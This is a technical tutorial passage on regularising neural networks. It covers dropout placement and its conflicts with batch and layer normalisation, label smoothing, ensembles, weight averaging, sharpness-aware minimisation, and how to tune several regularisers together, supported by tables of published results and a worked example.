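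Low-rank fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model cheaply. It freezes each large weight matrix W and trains a small correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has about 131,000 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W. Dropout usually applies only to the input of the correction:

output = Wx + BA × dropout(x)

Dropout adds no noise to the frozen part. By the linear-regression argument, with squared error and no further layers, it therefore penalises only the correction BA and pulls the model back towards its pretrained behaviour. A real language model has many non-linear layers, so whether this pull is useful has to be checked on validation data.

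When Srivastava and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their pretrained networks, dropout erased what the networks had learned if the learning rate was as high as for training from scratch. With lower learning rates, dropout reduced the final error.

### The conflict with batch normalisation

Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each activation and divides by its standard deviation. In training it measures both on the current batch. In use it relies on running averages stored during training. Dropout keeps the mean the same in both phases, but not the variance. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, worked out the difference. For an activation with mean c and variance v,

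variance in training = (c² + v)/(1 − p) − c²

variance in use = v

With c = 0 and p = 0.5, the variance at inference is half the stored value. Batch normalisation then divides by a standard deviation 1.41 times too large, which shrinks its output to 71% of the intended size. Later layers receive this wrongly scaled output, and the error can grow with depth.

Li and colleagues measured the damage on CIFAR-100. The table gives test error, averaged over five runs.

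| Network | No dropout | Rate 0.5, just before a batch normalisation layer | Same, with averages re-measured | Rate 0.1, after all batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet | 23.73% | 32.45% | 26.57% | 23.43% |
| ResNeXt | 17.78% | 19.04% | 18.24% | 17.77% |
| Wide ResNet | 19.17% | 21.08% | 20.70% | 19.17% |
| DenseNet | 22.58% | 31.45% | 26.98% | 21.86% |

They re-measured the averages by passing the training data through the trained network with dropout off, without changing the weights. This recovered much of the lost performance, but every network was still worse than with no dropout. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) had proposed the same fix in *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization*. Placing dropout after the last batch normalisation layer avoids the problem. On ImageNet, a single dropout layer with a rate of 0.2 just before the final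 probabilities lowered the error of three large networks by about 0.2 points each.

In a residual network, dropout can also go inside each block. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *How to Use Dropout Correctly on Residual Networks with Batch Normalization*, tested eight positions for it. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 73.5% without dropout and 74.0% with dropout between the block's last batch normalisation and its last weight layer. Positions earlier in the block lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 points, and dropout before the whole block reduced it to 18.3%.

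Dropout works well on a residual block's correction, before the skip connection is added, because the skip connection reduces the relative change in variance between training and use. Suppose the skip connection carries a variance of 9 and the correction a variance of 1, which dropout doubles in training. The next block then receives a variance of 11 in training and 10 in use, a ratio of 0.91, compared with 0.5 for the correction alone.

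Layer normalisation, common in transformers, avoids stored averages by measuring the mean and spread of each example's own activations. Ellmen, Errington and colleagues (2026) showed in *Correcting the Dropout-LayerNorm Expectation Gap Improves Protein Structure Models* that it still conflicts with a dropout layer directly before it. Dropout widens the spread in training, so the normalisation layer divides by a larger number than it does in use. Its outputs in use are therefore about 1/√(1 − p) times their training average, or 5% too large at a rate of 0.1. In this arrangement the full network poorly approximates the average of the thinned ones.

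Their correction multiplies the normalised values by roughly √(1 − p) when the model is in use, and it needs no retraining. It improved the main accuracy measure of all ten protein models they tested, by 0.3% to 13%, but the gain over the whole benchmark was not statistically significant for one of them, which predicts how drug molecules bind. In their small experiments with a skip connection between the dropout and the normalisation, a dropout rate of 0.1 caused little trouble.

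### Where to put it and what rates to try

The rates below are starting points. The hidden-layer and input rates come from Srivastava and colleagues and from *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook that describes 0.1 and 0.2 as common for fully connected layers. The attention and low-rank rates are conventional values. Every search over dropout rates should include zero.

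| Place | Drop rates to try |
|---|---|
| Fully connected hidden layers | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Numerical inputs, such as pixels | up to 0.2 |
| Transformer layers | 0.1 |
| Attention weights | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| Residual blocks (stochastic depth) | maximum of 0.1 to 0.5 |
| After the last batch normalisation layer | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Low-rank corrections | 0.05 to 0.1 |

Dropout leaves fewer units active, so a layer may need to be larger. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that if n units are best without dropout, a layer with dropout rate p should have at least n/(1 − p) units, or twice as many at p = 0.5. Their dropout networks also took two to three times as long to train, so comparing networks after the same short training time can make dropout look worse than it is.

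Dropout is usually on when training loss is measured and off when validation loss is measured, so a training loss above the validation loss does not by itself show that dropout is harming the network. To check for harm, a team can compare the network's training error with that of a network trained without dropout, measuring both with dropout off.

- If both training and validation error are higher with dropout, the network is underfitting, and a lower rate is the first thing to try.
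- If training error rises when dropout is switched off, the cause is probably a conflict with normalisation. Li and colleagues saw this in networks that misclassified training images in use that they had classified correctly during training. Moving the dropout layer is the best remedy.
- If training error stays near zero and validation error does not improve, the network is memorising despite the noise, as with the 100 MNIST digits. A higher rate may help, but a smaller network or more data may help more.

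## Smoothing labels, averaging models and seeking flat minima

Three more regularisers change the training targets, the final model or the gradient that training follows, but not the architecture or the training images. Almost all the evidence on them comes from image classifiers. The comparison by Opperman and colleagues, which also covered tabular data, tested none of the three.

### Label smoothing

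Label smoothing makes each training label slightly less certain. With K classes and a strength ε,

target for the correct class = 1 − ε + ε/K

target for every other class = ε/K

With 10 classes and ε = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. These are the average labels an annotator would give by guessing at random a tenth of the time and answering correctly otherwise.

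With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the network grows more confident, so training keeps widening the gap between the logit (raw score) of the correct class and the other logits. With smoothed labels, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the targets. Because probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, the best gap for targets of 0.91 and 0.01 is ln(0.91/0.01) = ln 91, or about 4.5. The loss is 0.50 at that gap and 0.90 at a gap of 10. As with mixup, a training loss that levels off well above zero is not a sign of underfitting.

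Smoothing takes no extra computation, but its effect on accuracy is often small. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reports that ε = 0.1 changed the accuracy of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 from 72.1% to 72.7%, a change about the size of the margin of error. It made no difference to the accuracy of an Inception network on ImageNet. Smoothing may help more when some training labels are wrong. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (Chen, Ziyin and colleagues, 2020) shows mathematically that it helps in that case, and that there is a single best ε.

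Label smoothing has a clearer effect on the predicted probabilities. Müller's team measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

| Task | Neither method | Label smoothing | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| ImageNet | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

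Temperature scaling did slightly better on all three tasks and needs no retraining. Smoothing also improved translation quality more than temperature scaling could. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) describes a similar gain in calibration for fine-tuned language models. *Regularization of ML models for Earth systems by using longer model timesteps* (2025) reports that some amounts of smoothing make calibration worse, so the strength still needs checking.

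### Where label smoothing does harm

A well-calibrated network can still be bad at distinguishing its mistakes from its correct predictions. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, studied networks that pass their least confident cases to a person. They trained image networks that differed only in the smoothing strength ε, and found that stronger smoothing made confidence a worse guide to which predictions were right. With only a 1% error allowed on accepted ImageNet images, the smoothed networks could accept almost none.

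The gradient explains why smoothing can damage the ranking of predictions by confidence. Suppose the network's chosen label is right with probability q on a group of inputs. Smoothing lowers the average target for that label from q to (1 − ε)q + ε/K, which adds a downward push of ε(q − 1/K) to its logit. With 10 classes and ε = 0.1, the push is 0.085 where q is 95% and 0.03 where q is 40%, so predictions that are likely to be right lose more confidence. A network that fitted the smoothed targets exactly would still rank its predictions correctly, but real networks fit some inputs badly. After training, rescaling each example's logits by their overall size largely repaired the ranking.

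Label smoothing also makes a network a worse teacher in distillation, where a small student network learns to copy the probabilities of a larger teacher. Müller's team trained a teacher on handwritten digits with dropout and ordinary labels. Its test error was 0.67%, and its student's was 0.74%. A teacher trained with smoothing instead of dropout had a lower error of 0.59%, but its student's error rose to 0.91%.

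They attribute this to the information in a teacher's small probabilities. A teacher trained on ordinary labels may give a particular cat photograph a slightly higher probability of "dog" than of "chair", which helps the student learn what cats look like. Smoothing trains the teacher to treat all wrong answers as equally unlikely. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) adds evidence that distillation and smoothing help in different ways. In language model pretraining, distillation helped most on words that are hard to predict, while smoothing, according to a formula for its benefit, helps mostly on easy ones.

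Label smoothing with ε around 0.1 is worth trying on any classifier when accuracy is the priority. It is a poor choice for a network that will be used to train another, or that will refer its uncertain cases to a doctor, unless the team also corrects how the network ranks cases by confidence.

### Averaging predictions

Networks trained from different seeds make partly different mistakes, and averaging their predictions cancels some of them. Suppose each of K networks gives a prediction with variance σ², and any two predictions have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is K variances of σ² plus K(K − 1) covariances of ρσ², and dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K². Therefore

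variance of the average = (Kσ² + K(K − 1)ρσ²)/K² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/K

The table sets σ² to 1.

| Networks | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Five networks give 80% of the possible reduction in variance whatever the correlation between them, so large ensembles are seldom worthwhile. Averaging does not reduce bias, so if every network has learned the same shortcut, the ensemble uses it too.

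*Enhanced accuracy through ensembling of randomly initialized auto-regressive models for time-dependent PDEs* (2025) tests ensembling with networks that predict how physical systems change over time. Averaged over three datasets, the ensemble's error was 15% lower than its best member's and 33% lower than its worst member's.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed using ensembles to estimate uncertainty as well. If the members disagree about an input, the prediction is doubtful. But their disagreement may show how much a larger network would help, and little about whether the training data covered that kind of input. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) proves that, for overparameterised models with fixed random features, an infinite ensemble is equivalent to a single infinitely wide model. It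 also cites experiments in which four ResNet-18s together made predictions similar to those of one network four times as wide.

*Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural Network-based Turbulence Closures* (2024) notes that training time, storage and the computation needed for each prediction all grow in proportion to the number of ensemble members. Repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate produces several members from one training run, but they are more alike than separately trained ones. By the formula, five members with a correlation of 0.9 do worse than two with a correlation of 0.5.

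An ensemble is worth the extra computation when errors have serious consequences and predictions are few, as with a hospital's daily scans, or when data are scarce but computing time is plentiful, as can happen with language models trained on limited text. A team that has already trained models from five random seeds to measure their variation can use them as an ensemble without further training.

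### Averaging weights along one run

Averaging the weights of several networks gives a single network that runs as fast as any one of them, but it usually predicts poorly if the originals were trained separately. Suppose a network has two hidden units that output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Unit A multiplies the input by 1, unit B multiplies it by −1, and the network outputs A − B, which always equals the input. A second network has the same units in the opposite order. The two networks make identical predictions, but their weights average to zero, so the averaged network always outputs zero.

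Weights from nearby points in one training run keep their units in the same order. They differ mostly by the noise of individual batches, which averaging removes. Stochastic weight averaging, introduced in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018), takes a plain average of weights saved in the last epochs, while the learning rate stays fairly high. An exponential moving average updates a second copy of the weights throughout training:

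average = d × average + (1 − d) × current weights

With d = 0.998 and an update every 16 steps, the average mostly covers the last 500 updates, or 8,000 steps.

In *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024) compared the two methods with ordinary training and reported each accuracy as the mean of three runs.

| Dataset and network | Final weights | Moving average | Stochastic weight averaging |
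|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.3% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.6% | 78.6% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.8% | 73.6% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 81.1% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 66.0% | 68.0% | 68.1% |

The benefits were larger when human annotators had mislabelled about 40% of the CIFAR-100 images. Ordinary training reached 55.5% accuracy and the moving average 65.2%, while a specialised method that trains two networks at once reached 71.1%. Averaging also made separate runs agree more. On CIFAR-100, two ResNet-18s trained from different seeds gave different labels to 18.8% of test images without averaging and to 11.7% with it.

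Averaging weights partly replaces lowering the learning rate, as *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) also proposes. In experiments by Morales-Brotons and colleagues, the averaged weights performed best before three-quarters of the schedule had passed, then got worse as the learning rate fell and the network memorised more. A team should therefore check the averaged weights on the validation set throughout training and keep the best version, even though ordinary weights usually need the full schedule.

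Batch normalisation needs care because its stored averages describe the activations of the original weights, not the averaged ones. With long averaging windows, accuracy collapsed until the researchers re-measured the activation averages on the training data. The method is a sensible default for image classifiers because it otherwise needs little more than memory for a second copy of the weights, about 90 megabytes for a ResNet-50.

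### Sharpness-aware minimisation

A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. The hope is that new data shift the loss surface slightly, which would do less harm at a flat minimum. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned this idea into a training method, SAM. It minimises the worst loss nearby instead of the loss at the current weights w:

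SAM loss = largest loss(w + e) over all shifts e of length at most r

They add ordinary weight decay to this loss. A good default for the radius r, which papers usually write as ρ, is 0.05.

Suppose one minimum has a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, and another has a loss of 0.01 and a curvature of 1. Moving a distance of 0.05 from either minimum raises the loss by half the curvature times 0.05². The loss is then 0.125 near the sharp minimum and 0.011 near the flat one. The sharp minimum is therefore better under the ordinary training objective, but the flat one is better under SAM's.

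Finding the worst shift exactly would take too long, so each step approximates it with two gradients.

1. Compute the gradient g on a batch at the current weights.
2. Move uphill to w + r × g/(length of g). If g is (3, 4), its length is 5, and with r = 0.05 the shift is (0.03, 0.04).
3. Compute the gradient again, on the same batch, at the shifted weights.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary step with the second gradient.

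Each step takes about twice the computation, so the fair comparison is with ordinary training for twice as many epochs. The table makes this comparison using ImageNet error rates from Foret's team. All the runs also used label smoothing and weight decay.

| Network | Ordinary, 200 epochs | SAM, 100 epochs | Ordinary, 400 epochs | SAM, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.3% | 22.5% | 22.3% | 21.4% |
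| ResNet-101 | 20.9% | 20.2% | 22.3% | 19.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 20.3% | 19.2% | 20.9% | 18.5% |

SAM helped most where ordinary training overfitted, in larger networks and longer runs, and did not help the smallest network on the smaller training budget. It also helped less when regularisation was already strong. On CIFAR-100, SAM cut the error of a PyramidNet with basic augmentation from 19.7% to 14.6%, but only from 10.6% to 10.3% when the network already had stronger augmentation and a form of stochastic depth. With 40% of CIFAR-10 labels randomly flipped, accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training, 90.0% with mixup and 93.4% with SAM.

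In practice, SAM can take more than twice as long as the ordinary method. In *Decentralized SGD with Controlled Disagreement Finds Flatter Minima* (2026), SAM broke down after about 30 epochs in 16-bit arithmetic. Without 16-bit arithmetic, it took about four times as long as the ordinary method.

### The dispute over flatness

SAM's success does not settle whether flatness is why networks generalise. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, pointed out that sharpness can change while the function stays the same. For example, if a network multiplies a positive input by a weight a and then by a weight b, its output depends only on ab, so a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same predictions. If the input and the target are both 1 and the loss is ½(ab − 1)², the largest curvature at a minimum is a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair of weights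 and about 100 for the second.

Researchers responded with measures that such rescaling does not affect, for example by changing each weight in proportion to its size. Raising both weights by 1% has the same effect on either version of the tiny network. Even these measures often fail to predict test error. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested one such measure on several collections of networks in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*.

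- Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, sharpness had almost no correlation with test error, or a negative one.
- Among 72 versions of a pretrained image model fine-tuned on ImageNet, the flatter ones did worse on out-of-distribution images.
- Among 50 language models fine-tuned with different seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04, although error on one out-of-distribution test ranged from 45% to 95%.
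- Among ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, sharpness did track test error, but only between networks with the same augmentation.

Some evidence still links flatness to generalisation. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) studied grokking and found that a flatness measure unaffected by rescaling consistently predicted when networks would generalise, according to *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026). Networks that the researchers steered away from flat solutions generalised much later. Grokking is rare, so these findings may not carry over to ordinary image classifiers.

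Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found evidence to the contrary in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds and used a sharpness measure that is unaffected by rescaling between layers.

| Training | Test accuracy | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 72.0% | 35 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 2,903 |
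| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 4,971 |

The flattest networks were the least accurate, and SAM made the networks sharper. Overconfidence may explain part of this. As Andriushchenko and colleagues note, once a network fits all its training data, enlarging its logits lowers both the loss and the measured sharpness. The unregularised networks had fitted all their training data, while those with augmentation and SAM had a training accuracy of about 98%. Sharpness may also partly reflect how fine a distinction the task requires. When Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate two rings of points, moving the rings closer together made the networks sharper, although all of them still classified every test point correctly.

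*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) argues that flatness alone cannot explain why deep learning needs so much data, and suggests that flat minima may generalise badly when data are scarce.

Measured flatness is therefore a poor way to choose between networks, and validation error is a better one. SAM is worth trying on a large network that still overfits despite good augmentation, provided the baseline gets the same computing time. A search over r can start with 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1.

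## Choosing and tuning a combination of regularisers

Most teams combine several regularisers, whose effects do not simply add up. Evidence about which regulariser to try first, and which settings to change together, comes from experiments that train the same networks with and without each one.

### One regulariser at a time

Opperman and colleagues tested nine methods in small networks on five numeric and five image datasets. They trained each network 15 times per method and compared its F1 score with that of the same network without the method. The F1 score accounts for both false alarms and misses and ranges from 0 to 1.

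Layer normalisation helped on five datasets and hurt on two. Batch normalisation helped on three and never hurt. Dropout helped on two. An L2 penalty (the plain form of weight decay) and pruning, which permanently removes weights, each helped on one. Adding small random values to the weights never helped. None of these methods helped on a set of 824 photographs of shoes.

The table gives F1 scores for dropout and random rotation on the image datasets.

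| Dataset | No regulariser | Dropout | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.477 | 0.741 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.810 | 0.644 | 0.793 |
| Balls, 30 types | 0.224 | 0.099 | 0.176 |
| Bean leaves | 0.561 | 0.470 | 0.564 |
| Shoes | 0.518 | 0.516 | 0.368 |

These results are a good reason not to add regularisers by habit, but weak evidence about how much each can achieve. A dropout rate of zero would have reproduced the baseline, so a well-tuned rate should not do 0.26 worse than the baseline on CIFAR-10. The regularised networks used the baseline's learning rate, size and number of epochs, although dropout usually needs a wider network and longer training. The study also tuned each method separately, so it cannot show how they work together.

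The rotation test was also harsh, turning training images by up to 180 degrees either way, so many photographs ended up nearly upside down. Flips and small crops, the most useful alterations in the augmentation studies, were not tested. The test sets were also small. With a tenth of the data held out, the shoes test set had about 82 photographs, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about ±11 points. Averaging over fifteen runs reduces the effect of the random seed, but not the effect of the choice of test images.

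### Joint tuning on tabular data

Kadra, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Well-tuned Simple Nets Excel on Tabular Datasets*, tuned the whole combination at once. They used the same fully connected architecture, with nine layers of 512 units, on 40 classification datasets of 452 to 416,188 records. For each dataset, an automated search chose which of 13 regularisers to switch on and how strong to make them, a total of 19 settings. Trying every combination of three values per setting would take more than a billion runs, so the search used the results so far to pick each new combination and stopped after 760 combinations or four days, whichever came first.

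The table compares several regularisation options against the same network without regularisers, using the published score for each dataset. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. CutMix here replaces some columns of one record with those of another.

| Regularisers, tuned per dataset | Better | Worse | Same | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay only | 25 | 14 | 1 | +0.2 points |
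| Dropout only | 30 | 8 | 2 | +0.8 points |
| CutMix only | 32 | 5 | 3 | +1.8 points |
| The same five regularisers everywhere | 32 | 8 | 0 | +2.1 points |
| Best combination found for each dataset | 35 | 5 | 0 | +2.7 points |

The combination chosen for each dataset was significantly better than any regulariser used alone. It is less clearly better than a fixed set of the five regularisers that the search chose most often, because it won on 23 datasets and lost on 15, a split that chance could easily produce. The evidence for using several regularisers is therefore stronger than the evidence for searching for a separate combination for each dataset.

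The dropout results also agree better with those of Opperman and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In the 2026 study, dropout was roughly neutral or slightly helpful on the five numeric datasets, changing the F1 score by between −0.003 and +0.014. The large drops in F1 were all on image datasets.

The tuned networks also beat XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many small decision trees, on 26 datasets and lost to it on 12. The advantage was statistically significant after 30 minutes of tuning but not after 15. The study's main weakness is that it split each dataset only once. The smallest dataset had only about 90 validation and 90 test records, so some of the wins could be due to chance.

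Later comparisons with more careful validation found a smaller performance gap between neural networks and tree methods. In *Tabular Data*, Zabërgja, Kadra and Grabocka (2024) used 68 datasets, ten-fold cross-validation and up to 100 tuning trials per method in each fold. Fully connected networks with skip connections ranked slightly above XGBoost and the similar method CatBoost, but the differences were not significant. Zabërgja and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between earlier studies to differences in how thoroughly they tuned the neural networks.

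*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets, trying 200 random settings for most models. CatBoost ranked first when each model used its single best setting, but neural networks ranked first when each model's predictions were a weighted average over several of its settings. A team that saves the validation and test predictions from every tuning run can build this average with almost no extra computation, although the averaged model takes longer to make predictions.

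Averaging also changes the best amount of regularisation. According to *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025), training without weight decay harms ensembles much less than single networks. A team that plans to use an ensemble should therefore choose the weight decay that minimises the ensemble's validation loss.

### Data size, model size and training length

On images, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *How to train your ViT?*, varied the regularisers together with the amount of data, the size of the network and the length of training. They trained vision transformers with 6 million to 307 million weights on ImageNet-1k, which has 1.3 million images, and on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many. Each network had 28 training recipes, made up of:

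- seven levels of augmentation, from none to strong mixup and RandAugment;
- either no dropout or stochastic depth, or both at a rate of 0.1;
- a weight decay of 0.03 or 0.1.

| Training data | Epochs | Images processed | Effect of augmentation, dropout and stochastic depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 300 | 0.4 billion | Almost every setting helped |
| ImageNet-21k | 30 | 0.4 billion | Hurt all but the largest networks |
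| ImageNet-21k | 300 | 4 billion | Helped more networks, still hurt the small ones |

The first two rows involve the same amount of computation. With ten times the data, each image appeared only a tenth as often, so the networks had less opportunity to memorise it and the regularisers mostly made learning harder. On ImageNet-1k, the right recipe helped about as much as ten times the data, but only when training used as much computation as the larger dataset would have needed.

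Steiner and colleagues advise trying augmentation before dropout and stochastic depth, because it helped in many more cases. Their comparison was uneven, though, because they tried six strengths of augmentation but only one of dropout and stochastic depth. Liu and colleagues got a large gain from stochastic depth at a higher rate. In the tabular results, CutMix alone did better than dropout alone, which also supports trying augmentation first.

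For most teams, starting from a pretrained network matters more than the choice of regularisers. On 3,000 photographs of pets, networks trained from scratch came nowhere near the accuracy of a fine-tuned pretrained network, however long they were trained. On 30,000 satellite images, networks trained from scratch with a hundred times more computation came close but were still less accurate.

Extra augmentation and regularisation did not help when Steiner and colleagues fine-tuned. However, *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery* (2026) reports that tuning weight decay, stochastic depth and augmentation together improved every pretrained network on sonar images, often the smaller ones most. The results may differ partly because sonar images look very different from the photographs used in pretraining. A team that is fine-tuning should try it both with and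 without the extra augmentation and regularisation.

Validation data that overlaps with the pretraining data can also distort the choice of recipe. Steiner and colleagues first chose among their networks using images held out from ImageNet-1k's training set, but the large networks had memorised those images while pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which contains them. When they instead chose using the ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues had collected independently, the accuracy of their largest transformer on ImageNet rose from 85.6% to 87.1%.

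### Settings to retune together

A regulariser's best strength depends on everything else that limits the fit. *A disciplined approach to neural network hyper-parameters* (2018) explains that a high learning rate already regularises, so the best weight decay is lower when the learning rate is higher. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021) found this pattern on small image datasets, with a correlation of −0.58 between the logarithms of the best learning rate and the best weight decay. Between datasets, the best weight decay varied by a factor of about 44 and the best learning rate by a factor of about 11.

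Regularisers can also make each other redundant. In *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) softened each training image's label according to how heavily they had altered the image. This helped when they used one kind of alteration, such as erasing random patches, but the benefit disappeared when they used TrivialAugment, which applies varied alterations.

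| If this changes | Retune | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Weight decay | Their product sets the relative size of each step |
| Batch size | Learning rate, then all regularisers | Larger batches have less noisy gradients, which can increase overfitting |
| Augmentation strength | Weight decay, label smoothing, number of epochs | Each makes the training data harder to fit |
| Dropout rate | Width of the layers, number of epochs | Fewer units are active at each step |
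| Amount of data | The strength of every regulariser | More data leaves less overfitting to prevent |
| Size of the network | Augmentation and dropout | Small networks underfit sooner |

Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* calls the setting under test, such as the dropout rate, a scientific hyperparameter. Nuisance hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, need retuning for each value of the scientific one to make the comparison fair. The other settings stay fixed, and the conclusion may not hold if they change. Opperman and colleagues fixed the learning rate, which they might instead have treated as a nuisance hyperparameter.

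### An order for tuning

The order below suits networks that take hours or days to train. It follows from the evidence above, but none of the studies cited compared it with another order.

1. **Check that the network can fit the data.** Turn every regulariser off and train on a few hundred examples until the training error is close to zero, then on the whole training set. If the network fails, look for a bug, a badly chosen learning rate or too small a network, because regularisers would only make the fit worse. Start from pretrained weights if suitable ones exist.
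2. **Fix the data and the split.** Correct the labels, remove duplicates and choose the validation score now, since changing any of them later makes earlier runs useless for comparison.
3. **Add augmentation.** Try a mild, a medium and a strong policy, and train for longer if the validation error is still falling at the end.
4. **Tune the learning rate and weight decay together.** Use a grid like Xin's, over the learning rate and its product with the decay.
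5. **Add other regularisers only while a gap remains.** Try dropout or stochastic depth first, one at a time, with zero among the rates. For each rate, rerun the few best combinations of learning rate and decay. Keep the addition only if it improves the validation score by more than the variation between seeds.
6. **Take things out.** Retrain without each regulariser in turn, drop any that makes no difference, and use the test set once at the end.

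If a run takes only minutes, as on most tabular datasets, a single automated search over all the settings can replace steps 3 to 5, but it needs plenty of validation data. When Kadra and colleagues added the learning rate to their search, the results were no better overall (21 wins and 18 losses), and balanced accuracy on a dataset of 1,000 records fell from 74.6% to 64.9%.

Cross-validation makes the choice more reliable on small datasets. Erickson and colleagues found that a single validation split made every model look much worse than it could be. *Twin* (2024) proposes a way to choose the learning rate and weight decay without a validation set. Averaged over four small image datasets, this method reached 76.2% with a ResNet-50, compared with 74.0% when a small validation set was used to choose them.

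### A worked example with invented curves

Suppose a team has 20,000 training images and 5,000 validation images. Its network has passed the first check by reaching zero training error without regularisers. The team then tries augmentation and very strong weight decay separately, measuring training error on unaltered images. All the figures below are invented.

| Epoch | No regulariser, training | No regulariser, validation | Augmentation, training | Augmentation, validation | Strong decay, training | Strong decay, validation |
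|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 22% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 29% |
| 20 | 5% | 19% | 12% | 18% | 22% | 25% |
| 40 | 1% | 18% | 6% | 14.5% | 18% | 21% |
| 60 | 0% | 18% | 4% | 13% | 17% | 20% |

Without a regulariser, the generalisation gap is 18 points. Augmentation halves it to 9 points and improves the network, since the validation error falls by 5 points while the training error rises by 4. Strong decay cuts the gap to 3 points, but only because the training error rises by 17 points. The validation error also rises by 2 points, so the network is worse.

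The team keeps the augmentation and doubles the number of epochs, because the validation error was still falling at the end of the run. This lowers the error to 11.9%. Searching the grid of learning rates and weight decays then lowers it to 10.8%, with a training error of 3%. The gap is still 7.8 points, so the team tries dropout. Rates of 0.1 and 0.2 give validation errors of 10.6% and 11.1%, too close to 10.8% to distinguish from noise, so the team decides not to use dropout. The final network has a much wider gap than the one with strong decay, but makes about half as many errors.

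### Signs of too much regularisation

A higher training error alone is not a fault, as the augmented network in the example shows. Regularisation is most clearly too strong when the training and validation errors are both higher than with a weaker setting. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a real case, in which a network learned to distinguish cats from trucks using 40 photographs of each. Augmentation alone gave 100% training accuracy and 80.6% validation accuracy. Weight decay alone, at 0.01, lowered training accuracy to 94.6% and validation accuracy to 75.9%, below the result with no regulariser. All the regularisers together did better than any one alone and beat the baseline by a few points.

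Other signs are worth checking:

- The training error levels off early and far above zero. Google's *interpreting loss curves* notes that a very high regularisation rate can stop a model from converging.
- Validation performance peaks early and then collapses along with training performance. On three of the image datasets, networks with random changes to their weights were ahead of the baseline early in training and far behind by the end. The same noise may be useful early and harmful later.

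The strength of one regulariser is a poor measure of the total regularisation. *TPV* (2025) sampled five combinations of weight decay, dropout and label smoothing, which ranked differently by weight decay than by label smoothing. A more direct test is to halve the strength of every regulariser and retrain. If the validation error falls, the original settings were too strong, and halving them again is worth trying.

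## Training language models on limited text

Developers have usually trained large language models with a single pass over a huge body of text, so the models overfit very little. Overfitting returns when text is scarce and developers repeat it, and it happens fastest when they fine-tune a pretrained model on a few thousand examples.

### One pass and many passes

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is a classifier's loss averaged over tokens, with the actual next token as the correct label. At a loss of 3.75, the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 2.4%, and at a loss of 3.43, about 3.2%.

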